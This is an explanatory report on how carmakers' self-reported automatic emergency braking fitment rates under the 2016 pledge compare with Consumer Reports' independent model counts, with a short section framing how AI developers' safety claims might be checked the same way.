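# Automatic emergency braking figures and the checking of AI developers' safety claims

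## Fitment rates, car variants and who does the counting

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision ahead of a car and brakes if the driver does not. Its main target is the rear-end crash. *The Use of Forward Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), a study by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the United States had about 1.7 million rear-end crashes in 2012. These were almost half of all two-vehicle crashes, and they killed 1,705 people. In one project that observed ordinary drivers in 100 cars, 87 percent of rear-end crashes involved some degree of inattention.

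In 2016 twenty car makers pledged to make AEB standard on nearly all their new cars, and from 2017 to 2026 makers reported each year what share of their US vehicles had it. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, did its own count and got different figures. Nothing found so far shows that the makers reported false numbers. The two sets of figures differ mostly because they measure different things, as a result of how companies build and sell cars.

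### How the system works

An AEB system needs a sensor that scans the road ahead. Radar measures the echo of radio waves it sends out, which gives the speed of the vehicle in front directly, but it also produces more false targets, such as bridges. Lidar uses laser light and locates objects more accurately, but gives less information about their movement. Cameras depend on image-recognition software and have roughly the limits of human eyesight, so they do worse in bad weather. Some makers combine two or more of these sensors.

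Software uses the sensor readings to work out how soon the car will hit whatever is in front of it. This time-to-contact is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. When it gets short, the car warns the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration. Many systems also press the brake pads lightly against the discs then, which saves about 30 milliseconds when the car brakes. In the tests that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was using in 2015, a car travelling at 45 mph towards a stopped vehicle had to warn the driver at least 2.1 seconds before contact, or about 140 feet away.

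If the driver brakes too gently after the warning, the system adds force. If the driver does nothing, the system brakes on its own, either fully at once or partially and then fully. Partial braking gives the driver one more cue and allows time for more sensor readings before the car brakes hard for an obstacle that may not exist. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* treats the warning, the automatic braking and the extra force as parts of a single AEB system.

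Cars that "have AEB" can behave very differently. Some systems operate only at city speeds, typically 55 mph and below, according to Consumer Reports' *Guide to Automatic Emergency Braking*. Even high-speed systems sometimes only make a crash less severe. Dirt, low sun and rain can stop the sensors from working.

### Why makers first sold it as an option

A car model usually comes in several variants, or trim levels, which differ in equipment and price. The cheapest is the base variant. A feature is standard equipment if every buyer of the model gets it without paying extra. Otherwise, a buyer who wants it has to choose a more expensive variant or add an option package.

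AEB began almost entirely as an optional extra. The NTSB found that, for the 2014 model year, makers offered a collision warning, with or without braking, as an option on 41.2 percent of new models. They made the complete warning-and-braking system standard on 4 of 684 models. Lowy (2015), in *Automakers commit to put automatic brakes in all cars*, reported for the Associated Press that AEB was typically an option on higher-priced makes such as Cadillac, Infiniti and Lexus. Makers often bundled it with heated seats or faux leather.

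Part of this was habit, since new equipment tends to appear on luxury cars first. The makers' trade association also defended it on principle, opposing any government requirement and arguing that buyers should decide whether to pay for the technology. The NTSB put more weight on incentives. The government's five-star safety rating could give a car with highly effective collision avoidance the same stars as a car with none, so a maker gained nothing in the rating by putting the system on every car. Technical difficulty does not seem to be the reason, at least for Volkswagen, which offered the complete system on almost all its cars in Europe but not on any of its 2014 US models, even as an option.

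Some of the price gaps lasted. In 2020 Consumer Reports used carmakers' shopping websites to price safety features on the 15 best-selling models in the United States. Most had AEB with pedestrian detection as standard, but a buyer who wanted it on the Chevrolet Silverado 1500, a pickup truck, had to spend $16,735 (60 percent) more than the base price. The National Consumers League, an advocacy group, was still objecting to this kind of bundling in *Safety Is Not for Sale* (2026), though its complaint covers safety equipment in general and draws on the same 2020 study.

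### Production share and model share

A fitment rate is the share of vehicles that have a given feature. To calculate one, somebody has to choose what to count.

Suppose a carmaker sells a single model and builds 90 cars of a variant with AEB and 10 of a base variant without it. Its production share, the number of vehicles built with the feature divided by all vehicles built, is 90 percent. Its model share, the number of models with the feature standard on every variant divided by all models, is zero because the base variant of its only model lacks AEB.

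Both figures are correct. If this maker announced "90 percent", it would be telling the truth about its production. But the announcement would be incomplete for someone who can afford only the base variant, because that buyer cannot get AEB.

If the same maker adds three luxury models, builds two cars of each, and puts AEB in all six, the model share jumps from zero to 75 percent (three models out of four). The production share rises only from 90 percent to about 91 (96 cars out of 106). A model count can therefore overstate a maker's progress as well as understate it. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, cautions about its own charts that counting vehicle lines "can be deceiving", because new safety features usually arrive on luxury cars that sell in low numbers. It therefore also publishes a figure that weights each line by the number of vehicles on the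 road.

Sources differ on what counts as a model. The NTSB's list for 2014 gives the Silverado 1500 six rows, split by cab and by two- or four-wheel drive, while Consumer Reports counted the same truck as one model in 2020. Lists are also harder to compile because brochures use dozens of names for AEB, including Pre Sense Front at Audi and EyeSight at Subaru.

Optional equipment causes the most trouble. In most of its earlier studies, HLDI measured "availability", which counts a feature as present on a vehicle line whether it is standard or optional. A line where one buyer in twenty pays for AEB therefore counts the same as a line where every car has it. HLDI did not know what percentage of cars had an optional feature, and later estimated it from the purchase rates that some manufacturers disclosed.

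A carmaker knows how many of its cars left the factory with automatic emergency braking (AEB), and outsiders mostly have to ask. The share of cars produced with AEB is therefore usually a self-report, a figure supplied by the company it describes. Anyone can look up online whether the base variant of a car has AEB, so an independent count, which an outsider makes without relying on the company's total, tends to be a count of models rather than individual cars.

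### Is it there, does it work, does it reduce harm?

Both shares measure only whether the feature is fitted. Finding out whether it works takes an independent test, run by an outsider. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran the first such tests in the United States in 2013, the AEB on an Audi A4 cut the car's speed by 11 mph in a 12 mph run at a stationary target. At 25 mph it did not activate, but any fitment count would still include that Audi as a car with AEB.

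NHTSA's figures for 2022 show the same distinction across the whole market. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built that year had an AEB system. About 65 percent of new vehicles, based on the makers' sales projections for the 2022 model year, met the test procedures for braking behind another vehicle in the agency's ratings programme. A working system could satisfy the makers' pledge and still miss the programme's full requirements, because the makers had promised to meet only a subset of its requirements on warnings (IIHS, 2016).

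A system can also pass on a test track and make little difference on the road. To find out whether AEB reduces harm, researchers need crash records and must know which of the cars in them had the system. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* used police reports from 22 states to compare the crash rates of cars with and without the technology, within the same models, for five makes that sold it as an option. The researchers sorted the cars by trim level or, in some cases, by lists of identification numbers that the manufacturers supplied. Because AEB was optional, they had otherwise similar cars to compare. Volvo's low-speed system was standard, so they had to compare cars that had it with other companies' cars.

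### The bodies and who pays them

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is a federally funded agency within the US Department of Transportation. Under a 1966 law, it writes the safety standards that every new vehicle must meet. Makers certify their own vehicles without NHTSA's approval before sale, and NHTSA requires a recall if a vehicle fails a standard. It also runs the New Car Assessment Program, the source of the five-star ratings.

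Three insurance associations founded IIHS, a private non-profit, in 1959. HLDI is its sister organisation. Insurers and their associations "wholly" support both, according to IIHS's *Member groups*, and each insurer pays in proportion to the premiums it collects. The IIHS-HLDI *Membership* page puts the total at more than 100 companies, which write 94 percent of private car liability premiums in the United States. Insurers pay out when cars crash, so IIHS's funders gain from brakes that work and have no obvious reason to flatter a car maker. IIHS is less detached from the pledge, because it and NHTSA challenged the industry to make the commitment, helped settle the details, and then took on publishing the makers' progress.

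Readers provide most of Consumer Reports' income. Its *Financials* show revenue and support of $244.4 million in the year to May 2025, including $208.3 million from subscriptions, newsstand and other sales and $32.5 million from contributions. It accepts no advertising. It buys every car it tests from a dealership, about 50 a year, to get the trims and options that people buy rather than the versions makers would prefer to show. To test AEB, it drives each car at 20 mph towards a foam car.

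Consumer Reports' *Commercial Service Partners* discloses that the organisation collects a fee from TrueCar, a car-shopping network, when members buy vehicles through participating dealers, and may earn commissions from online retailers. It says that the organisation has no financial relationship with any dealer. Consumer Reports also campaigns on the subject, which probably matters more for its count of models. It has urged Congress to make these systems compulsory, and it gives extra points in its ratings to tested models that have them on every variant. This explains its choice of what to count, but does not make its figures wrong. An outsider's figures can also contain errors. In the 2020 pricing study, Consumer Reports first put the extra cost of blind spot warning on a Ford F-150 at $15,805, then cut the figure to $12,285 after Ford sent it better information.

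### The question about AI developers

AI developers also make public statements about safety. They describe their safeguards, which are measures to prevent harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out attempts at misuse, or monitoring how people use it. Much of this appears in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. A developer may offer several models at once, each through several products, such as a chat app for the public and a programming interface for other companies. Outsiders want to know which models and products a safeguard covers, and what share of all use they account for. This report calls this safeguard coverage. Outsiders also want to know whether the safeguard works where it is switched on.

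## The 2016 braking pledge and the car makers' yearly figures

The car makers' record begins with a pledge that twenty companies made in almost the same words. Ten makers signed up in September 2015, and in March 2016 NHTSA and IIHS announced that twenty had joined, accounting for more than 99 percent of the US market.

### What the makers promised

Beuse (2016), in *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology*, put the makers' letters into a public docket, an online file of the papers in a NHTSA proceeding. The letters follow one template, and Fiat Chrysler's still has the placeholder "(Name of automaker)" where its own name should be. Each maker commits to make AEB standard on "substantially all" of its light vehicles. The letters define this as 95 percent of the vehicles built for sale in the United States in a production year, which runs from 1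 September to 31 August.

The deadline depended on the vehicle's weight rating, which is the most it may weigh with passengers and cargo. The makers had until the 2022-23 production year for vehicles rated at 8,500 pounds or less, which include most cars and ordinary pickups. They had until 2025-26 for those rated between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, mostly big pickups and vans.

Makers could leave police cars and other emergency vehicles out of the count. They could also leave out a model within 12 months of a redesign or the end of its production, provided that the new version had AEB as standard or there was no new version. Cars with manual gearboxes were exempt until 2024-25.

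The pledge set a modest minimum performance. In IIHS's braking test, a car drives at a stationary target five times each at 12 mph and 24 mph. It passes if it slows by more than 10 mph on average at either speed, or by more than 5 mph on average at both. A car can therefore pass while still hitting the target at just under 19 mph in the faster runs and just under 7 mph in the slower ones. Even the Audi A4 that IIHS tested in 2013 would have passed, on its low-speed result alone.

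The system also had to warn the driver at least 2.4 seconds before a collision if the car ahead was braking, and at least 2.0 seconds before if it was only moving more slowly. The makers left out NHTSA's third warning test, in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle. They also left out the extra brake force for drivers who press the pedal too gently.

### How they reported their progress

From 2017, each maker was to file a report in the docket by 31 October, giving the proportion of its vehicles that conformed. According to NHTSA, makers use a standard form to report how many vehicles they built and how many comply. The maker itself attests that its systems meet the minimum performance, and the letters do not provide for anyone else to test them. Once a maker has shown that it meets the 95 percent target, it may stop filing.

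The makers promised to make AEB standard, but the yearly figure counts every vehicle that has a conforming system, including those whose buyers paid extra for it. NHTSA's first release of results, for the 2017 production year, listed seven makers under "vehicles with AEB standard" and thirteen under "vehicles produced with AEB". General Motors was in the second list, with 551,777 of its 2.8 million vehicles, or 20 percent. Later releases put all twenty makers in a single column showing the production share, which a maker could raise by persuading more customers to buy the option.

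### From 30 percent to the target

The twenty makers together fitted AEB to about 30 percent of their vehicles in 2017. The share rose to about half in 2018, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*.

The car makers' figures rose at very different rates, which the average does not show. Toyota went from 56 to 90 percent in one year. Ford was at 6 percent in 2018, 65 percent in 2019 and 91 percent in 2020, according to IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019) and *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Fiat Chrysler was still at 14 percent in 2020, three years before the deadline. It became part of Stellantis, which reported 43 percent for 2021 and 96 percent for 2022.

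Consumer Reports' *Two more automakers cross finish line* pointed out that the pledge had no interim milestones, so the slow makers had not yet broken it. General Motors used almost all the time available, reporting 73 percent for 2022 and 98 percent for 2023, the deadline year. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) announced that all twenty makers had met the target for the lighter class.

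General Motors made AEB standard on more of its models, which makes the company's 25-point jump in the last possible year less suspicious. *GM Now Including Automatic Emergency Braking In Almost All Its Vehicles* (2023), from the trade news site GM Authority, found AEB standard on 42 percent of the company's models for the 2021 model year and 93 percent for 2024. These figures count models rather than vehicles produced, so they cannot confirm the 98 percent, but they make a large rise in production easy to believe.

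The table gives the reported percentages for eight of the twenty makers, from the yearly releases by NHTSA and IIHS. Each production year ends in August of the year shown. An asterisk marks a figure that IIHS carried over from an earlier year.

| Maker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota/Lexus | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+* |
| Honda/Acura | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
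| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99* | 99* |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Ford/Lincoln | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler/Stellantis | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96* |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

### Reading the entries

Some of these figures are lower than a simple count of cars with automatic brakes would be. Most Jaguar Land Rover models had AEB by 2019 and 2020, but the company is listed at zero for both years because it had not reported that the systems met the pledge's performance requirements. Every Volvo had low-speed automatic braking in 2017, but the company's figure was 68 percent because some of its cars lacked the kind of collision warning that the pledge required.

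Tesla's figure of 99.8 percent for 2017, by contrast, overstates how many of its cars had active AEB throughout the year. The company had put AEB on nearly all its cars, some of them through a software update, but the feature was inactive on some vehicles for part of that year. A production share is based on the equipment in each car, so it can include cars whose AEB is switched off.

The exemption for manual gearboxes matters most for Subaru, which reported 99 percent for 2020. Subaru did not offer AEB with a manual gearbox, and on three of its models the automatic cost extra. The pledge allowed the company to leave manual cars out of its figures until 2024-25.

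NHTSA also revised a few of the 2017 figures later. Between its first release and a table published two years afterwards, BMW's figure for 2017 fell from 58 percent to 28, Kia's rose from 5 to 11, and Ford's fell from 2 to 1. NHTSA gave no explanation, but the makers may have corrected their filings, or the agency may have changed its reading of what conforms. Revisions in both directions would be unexpected if makers had been inflating their early results, but BMW's figure changed so much that it is of little use.

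By 2022 the entries had become less informative. Audi, Mazda, Toyota and Volkswagen, which had exact percentages the year before, were listed only as "95+". BMW and Tesla filed nothing, which the pledge allowed, so IIHS repeated their old figures. In the 2023 table, seven of the twenty entries are "95+", carried over from an earlier year or, in Toyota's case, both.

Honda passed the target in 2021 with 96 percent, then fell to 93 percent in 2022. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) attributes the drop to supply chain problems. The drop is on record because Honda kept reporting. If BMW or Tesla had faced the same problems that year, the published table would still have shown their carried-over figures of 99 and 100 percent. There is no evidence that either did, but readers can easily mistake a carried-over figure for a current one when it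 applies to the year in which the maker reported it.

Official summaries sometimes rounded up as well. NHTSA (2020) announced that ten makers were installing AEB in "all new passenger vehicles", but two of them, Hyundai and Mazda, had reported 96 percent, so the regulator's description was less accurate than the makers' own figures.

### How a total can hide a group

Only five or six of the makers build vehicles in the 8,501-10,000 pound class for the US market, depending on the year. Ford had AEB on 62 percent of these vehicles in 2020, when General Motors and Mercedes-Benz had it on none. General Motors reported no percentage for the class in 2022. In 2023 it reported 6 percent, compared with 78 percent at Ford and 100 percent at Mercedes-Benz and Nissan.

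Even so, in 2023 IIHS listed General Motors among the makers that already met the 95 percent threshold with their heavier vehicles included. Both statements can be true. Suppose a maker builds a million vehicles, 970,000 in the lighter class and 30,000 in the heavier one.

| | Built | Share with AEB | Number with AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter class | 970,000 | 98% | 950,600 |
| Heavier class | 30,000 | 6% | 1,800 |
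| Total | 1,000,000 | 95.2% | 952,400 |

The maker passes, although 28,200 of the 30,000 people who buy its heavier vehicles do not get AEB. It would still pass, with 95.06 percent, if it removed AEB from the other 1,800 buyers' vehicles.

This works only when the heavier class is small. If 50,000 of the same maker's million vehicles were heavier ones, its total would be 93.4 percent, below the target. General Motors' percentages therefore imply that heavier vehicles made up no more than about 3 or 4 percent of the output it counted. IIHS did not publish the volumes.

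In 2023, Stellantis had fitted AEB to 47 percent of its heavier vehicles, about eight times General Motors' share, but still had not reached the combined target. It had fitted AEB to 96 percent of its lighter vehicles, only one percentage point above the target for that class.

The makers may have promised more than this. In March 2016 NHTSA and IIHS announced that AEB would be standard on "virtually all trucks" between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds by September 2025, which most readers would take as a promise about those trucks. Honda similarly wrote that it would fit AEB to "substantially all" such vehicles if it ever sold them. The other letters are ambiguous, because they set a date for each weight class but define the 95 percent only once, for light vehicles in general. IIHS has since settled on the combined total.

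On that basis the pledge is now complete. On 2 December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that Stellantis, the last remaining maker, had reported AEB on 100 percent of its heavier vehicles for the year to August. IIHS said that the pledge had no separate target for heavier vehicles and that Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis had equipped all of theirs. It gave no current percentage for Ford or General Motors. Someone shopping for a Chevrolet Silverado 2500HD, a General Motors pickup in this class, cannot tell from the announcement whether the truck will have AEB. IIHS's president, David Harkey, advised buyers to check the specification sheet or ask the dealer.

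### The objection of May 2016

Safety campaigners opposed relying on pledges before the car makers had filed any figures. In January 2016 Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, president emeritus of the advocacy group Public Citizen, petitioned NHTSA to make AEB compulsory by regulation. They wrote again on 23 May, after the pledge was announced, and called the agency's reliance on unenforceable pledges an "abdication of its regulatory responsibilities" (Consumer Watchdog, 2016).

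Their main complaint was about enforcement. The pledge lacked the compliance tests and compulsory recalls that back up a federal standard. If a car's brakes fell short of the promised performance, no agency or member of the public could take the maker to court. A company could also drop the commitment at any time without telling anyone.

The campaigners also thought the pledge's requirements were too weak. It did not cover one vehicle in twenty from the start, and NHTSA had not said how many more the exemptions would remove. The pledge allowed a system that slowed a car from 12 mph to 2 mph, although Honda was already selling one that could stop a car from 40 mph. The campaigners noticed that the letters gave the speed of IIHS's faster test as 24 mph, while IIHS ran it at 25. They predicted that the weak targets and long lead time would "freeze" the technology at a very low level.

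The government argued that the pledge would be faster than making a rule, and the campaigners disputed that as well. The pledge's first deadline was more than six years away and its second almost ten, while the transport secretary, Anthony Foxx, had recently said that making a rule takes three to four years.

NHTSA turned the petition down in January 2017. It argued in the Federal Register (2017) that a rule would delay standard AEB by up to three years, possibly longer. The agency counted more than Foxx had, including the research needed before a rule and the time makers need afterwards to redesign their cars, and said the whole process often takes six to ten years. IIHS estimated that having AEB three years sooner would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. NHTSA also saw no evidence of a market failure that would justify a regulation. It expected the pledge, together with its own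 safety ratings and those of IIHS and Consumer Reports, to bring much the same benefits as the rule the campaigners wanted. If this proved wrong, it could still write a rule later.

### Who was right

NHTSA's forecast about fitment proved correct. All twenty makers reached the target for lighter vehicles on time, fifteen of them early. It is harder to say how much of this the pledge caused. The agency partly credited safety ratings, and some makers might have fitted AEB anyway because buyers had come to expect it.

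The claim of three years cannot be tested directly, since nobody knows how a rule begun in 2016 would have gone, but the timetable of a later federal rule offers a rough comparison. Congress ordered that rule in November 2021, as the NTSB noted in its comments on the draft. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024, and makers have until 2029 to comply, about eight years after Congress's order. At the same pace, a rule that began with the petition of January 2016 would have taken effect around the start of 2024, a little over a year after the pledge's first deadline year began. In November 2026 NHTSA moved to push the 2029 date back to 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*), and on that longer timetable the gap is about three years. The comparison probably overstates the pledge's advantage, because the federal rule requires far more of the brakes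 than the pledge did, and a less ambitious rule might have taken less time.

For heavier vehicles, the argument that a pledge would work faster than regulation was weak from the start. NHTSA (2016) gave 2025 as the earliest year it could realistically introduce a regulation, and the pledge's deadline for the heavier class was the production year starting in September 2025. By the agency's own estimate, then, the pledge saved no time for buyers of big pickups and vans. A maker could also meet the pledge's target while leaving most of these vehicles without AEB.

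The letters in the docket require a yearly figure with a date and a definition, so the campaigners were wrong to write that the pledge did not set out what the makers would report. The campaigners were also wrong that the technology would stop improving. By 2022, IIHS had found that most makers' standard systems earned its top grade, well above the pledge's minimum, and it later brought in tougher tests.

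Their objection about checking still stands. The record of the pledge consists of the makers' own percentages and their assurances that the systems conform. No contradictory evidence has turned up, and IIHS's tests of individual models give the assurances some independent support, but nobody was responsible for auditing the totals. Every maker kept the pledge, so nobody had to enforce it. If General Motors had stopped at 73 percent, NHTSA could not have fined it or ordered a recall under the pledge, but could have criticised the company publicly or begun writing the rule it had declined to write in 2017.

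## Consumer Reports' count of models with braking on every variant

Consumer Reports supported the braking pledge and agreed to help monitor it. It counted the models on sale that had AEB on every variant, but did not check the makers' totals. *Automakers Making Progress* (2017), a statement from its policy division, Consumers Union, put the share of such models at 19 percent for the 2017 model year. For 2017, the makers reported AEB on about 30 percent of their vehicles.

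The makers' figure is higher mainly because it includes optional AEB. In the 2017 production year, General Motors built more vehicles with AEB than any maker except Toyota. But Consumer Reports' figures for 2019 models, published by NHTSA, show that General Motors had no model with AEB on every variant.

### How the count works

Consumer Reports counts a model as having AEB only if every trim level has it, so a model with AEB on nine of ten variants counts as not having it. The system need only work at city speeds and does not have to meet the pledge's performance standard.

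Consumer Reports' count does not depend on the makers' totals, but it relies on each model's specifications, which ultimately come from the maker.

Consumer Reports supplied its figures each December, before it had specifications for every model of the coming year. In December 2019 it lacked them for five models, two of them Porsches. Porsche's figure was 38 percent, which matches three models out of eight. If that was the count, including the two missing models would have put the figure between 30 and 50 percent. LaChance's *Ford, Honda latest to meet pledge to equip nearly all vehicles* reproduced the 2021 table for the car repair trade. The table's notes list 21 missing models from five brands, as well as everything made by Fiat.

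### Why IIHS printed the two figures together

From March 2019, NHTSA and IIHS published tables that listed the makers' production shares beside Consumer Reports' model shares. They did not explain why, but the text around the tables suggests it was because the makers' yearly figures included optional AEB and because, as IIHS pointed out, only standard equipment guarantees that every vehicle has the system.

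In December 2019, IIHS also used Consumer Reports' column as a forecast, taking the number of 2020 models with standard AEB as a sign that many makers would do better the following year. That is presumably why the table set the coming year's models beside the past year's production. This arrangement suits a forecast but makes it hard to compare the two measures. Ford, for example, appeared with AEB on 65 percent of its vehicles and 79 percent of its models. The figures differed because Ford was adding AEB very quickly and the second figure was for newer cars, not because the system was concentrated on cars that few people bought.

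Some readers still mixed up the columns. CNN Business (2020) reported that 47 percent of the vehicles General Motors sold had automatic braking "as a standard feature", and credited the percentages to an analysis by the safety groups. The 47 percent was General Motors' own unaudited figure, so the article presented a self-report as an independent finding. The figure covered vehicles built rather than sold, and did not distinguish between standard and optional equipment.

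The December 2022 release no longer included Consumer Reports' column. IIHS gave no reason, but fifteen of the twenty makers had reached the target by then, so there was less to forecast.

### The same year's cars, counted both ways

A fairer comparison is between Consumer Reports' figures for 2020 models, which IIHS published in December 2019, and the figures for the vehicles that makers built between September 2019 and August 2020, which IIHS published a year later. An asterisk marks a maker for which Consumer Reports lacked the specifications of one or two models.

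| Maker | Models with AEB on every variant (%) | Vehicles built with AEB (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru | 50 | 99 | +49 |
| Maserati | 0 | 48 | +48 |
| Mitsubishi | 0 | 39 | +39 |
| Kia | 46* | 75 | +29 |
| General Motors | 21 | 47 | +26 |
| Honda/Acura | 71 | 94 | +23 |
| Porsche | 38* | 55 | +17 |
| Hyundai/Genesis | 81 | 96 | +15 |
| Audi | 86 | 99 | +13 |
| Ford/Lincoln | 79 | 91 | +12 |
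| Nissan/Infiniti | 81 | 93 | +12 |
| Mazda | 86* | 96 | +10 |
| Volkswagen | 88 | 98 | +10 |
| Fiat Chrysler | 8 | 14 | +6 |
| BMW | 95* | 99 | +4 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 94 | 97 | +3 |
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Toyota/Lexus | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| Volvo | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 92 | 0 | −92 |

Once the years match, the production share is higher than the model share for sixteen makers, equal for three and lower only for Jaguar Land Rover. In IIHS's printed table, six makers had a higher model share, and for five of them the difference in dates was enough to cause this. For 2019 models, matching the years reduces the number of makers with a higher model share from eight to one, again Jaguar Land Rover.

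The match is still not exact, because not every car's model year begins on 1 September. Maserati's production share in 2022 was 71 percent, but the company told reporters that AEB was standard on its whole 2023 model-year line-up. Claims Journal's *Fifteen Automakers Reach Automatic Braking Goals this Year* (2022) reported the company's explanation that the 71 percent described production from the model year that had ended in August.

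Whether an automaker kept its pledge also depends on the measure. The pledge was for 95 percent of vehicles, and ten automakers had reached that by August 2020. Consumer Reports now describes it, on a page about its 2026 safety ratings, as a pledge for 95 percent of new models. By that standard, only Tesla, Volvo, Toyota and, narrowly, BMW would have passed with their 2020 cars.

### Where the differences come from

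Subaru's gap comes from its manual cars, which had no AEB and which the pledge let it leave out of the production figure. Any model sold with a manual gearbox failed Consumer Reports' test, however few people bought one. Subaru's share for 2021 models was 57 percent, which is consistent with four of seven models passing and only the three with a standard manual gearbox failing. According to LaChance, manual cars were a tiny fraction of the company's output, so the 99 percent figure described the Subarus on the road well. It did not describe the cars available to buyers who wanted a manual or could not afford the extra charge for an automatic.

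At Honda, 29 percent of models had at least one variant without AEB, but only 6 percent of the vehicles in Honda's report lacked the system. The releases do not identify these variants. If these models also made up 29 percent of Honda's output, about four in five cars of those models had AEB. Either the variants without it or the models themselves must therefore have sold in small numbers.

Maserati sold only a few models, and each had some variant without AEB, so its model share was zero even though nearly half its cars had the system. Timing may partly explain Mitsubishi's zero. All its 2021 models were due to have AEB, and any built before the end of August 2020 would have raised its production share without affecting the count of 2020 models.

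Toyota's model share and production share are both 97 percent, but the match is partly luck. A maker that left AEB off one best-selling base variant could have a high model share and a much lower production share. Toyota's remaining 3 percent of models and 3 percent of vehicles need not be the same cars.

Jaguar Land Rover is the exception because the two columns used different criteria for its brakes. Consumer Reports counted them, while the makers' column left them out because the company had not declared that they met the pledge's requirements. Jaguar Land Rover told CNN Business that it offered a version of automatic braking on all its vehicles, and that its 2021 vehicles would have a version that complied with the agreement. This suggests that the earlier version fell short, though nobody published a test confirming this. IIHS wrote in its 2019 note to the table that none of the company's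 vehicles conformed, but its wording in 2020 was more cautious, stating only that the company had not reported that they did.

A shopper would have concluded from the production column that no Jaguar had automatic brakes, but from the model column that nearly all of them had brakes as good as a Volvo's. In this case the production figure, which came from the company itself, was the stricter of the two.

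### What the missing equipment cost

The model count shows which makers left some buyers without AEB, but not how much those buyers would have had to pay to get it. *A High Price on Safety*, Consumer Reports' June 2020 study of the 15 best-selling models, priced two features: AEB that also detects pedestrians, and blind spot warning, which alerts the driver to a vehicle travelling alongside and slightly behind.

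Pedestrian braking was standard on 13 of the 15. The Ram 1500 pickup did not offer it at all, and getting it on the Chevrolet Silverado 1500 added $16,735 to the base price. Consumer Reports complained in its review of the Silverado that automatic braking came only on high-end trim levels, so the $16,735 also paid for everything else those trims included, and the braking alone would have cost far less.

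The Silverado also had the top rating, "superior", in IIHS's test of how well cars avoid hitting other vehicles. IIHS's *2020 Chevrolet Silverado 1500* labels this as a rating for an optional system. The base truck had no automatic brakes, but anyone who missed the label could have bought it believing it had some of the best on the market.

Blind spot warning was much less common. It was standard on three of the 15 models and unavailable on one. For the other 11, the median extra cost was $2,510, with a range of $590 to $12,285, the highest being for a Ford F-150. A Ford spokesperson told the car news site Torque News that the base F-150 is typically a work truck for fleet customers, who want to choose their own options, and that buyers could get the feature for less than the price of an average F-Series truck. This is a reasonable objection to treating the base price as the typical buyer's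 starting point. The study's published results include prices but not sales by variant, so they don't show how many private buyers faced the full $12,285.

A month before the price study, Consumer Reports found that pedestrian detection was standard on 61 percent of all 2020 models, up from 38 percent in 2019. Among the 15 best-sellers, the share was 87 percent. If best-selling models were also more likely to have ordinary AEB as standard, that would help explain why production shares were usually higher than model shares.

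Consumer Reports attributed part of that rise to its own ratings and those of IIHS, since both had announced in February 2019 that they would give pedestrian detection more weight. The timing is consistent with this, but carmakers plan equipment well in advance, and some of the 2020 models may have been due to get the feature anyway.

### Bundles after 2020

As AEB became standard, the argument about bundling shifted to other equipment. Friedberg (2023), in *A Blind Spot in Safety*, repeated the pricing exercise for Consumer Reports with blind spot warning on 14 popular models that weighed 4,000 pounds or more. These models made up 26 percent of US sales of non-commercial vehicles in 2022. Only three had the feature on the cheapest variant. Buyers of the five best-sellers would have paid an average of about $1,600 extra for the cheapest variant that offered it.

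Friedberg went through each maker's online order process to the end and found that the advertised price was often too low. The table gives the results for the four best-selling trucks. The last column is the price difference between the cheapest variant and the first one with blind spot warning as standard.

| Truck | Advertised price of the option | Actual price | Step up to a variant with it as standard |
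|---|---|---|---|
| Ford F-150 | $655 | $1,455 | $8,105 |
| Chevrolet Silverado 1500 | $1,085 | $1,735 | $20,900 |
| Ram 1500 | $595 | $2,290 | $26,340 |
| GMC Sierra 1500 | $835 | $1,760 | $28,600 |

The prices rose because the option required a second package. A Ram buyer who wanted the $595 warning system also had to take a $1,695 set of extras that included carpet, floor mats, a cloth bench seat and six months of satellite radio. The names were also confusing. Ford listed "Co-Pilot 360 Technology" as standard on every Bronco, but blind spot warning came only with the optional "Co-Pilot 360".

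An outsider who counts features also has to decide what qualifies, as Friedberg did with Tesla. Tesla advertised blind spot warning on all its cars, but Friedberg counted the Model Y as having none because the car showed only a small wiggly line on the driving display, away from the mirrors, and gave no extra warning when the driver signalled. The National Consumers League listed blind spot warning among the Model Y's safety features after looking at Tesla's website in December 2025. Tesla may have changed the system in between, but two consumer groups could easily disagree about the same car.

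Friedberg did not have sales figures for each variant but found two installation rates from Wards Intelligence, an industry data firm. In the 2022 model year, 22.6 percent of Silverados and 28.8 percent of Ram 1500s had blind spot warning. The main weakness of a model count is that it fails a model if any variant lacks the feature, regardless of how many buyers go without it. Several Subaru models and the Silverado all fail, although perhaps one Subaru buyer in a hundred went without AEB, or slightly more with the manual cars included, while more than three in four Silverado buyers went without blind spot warning.

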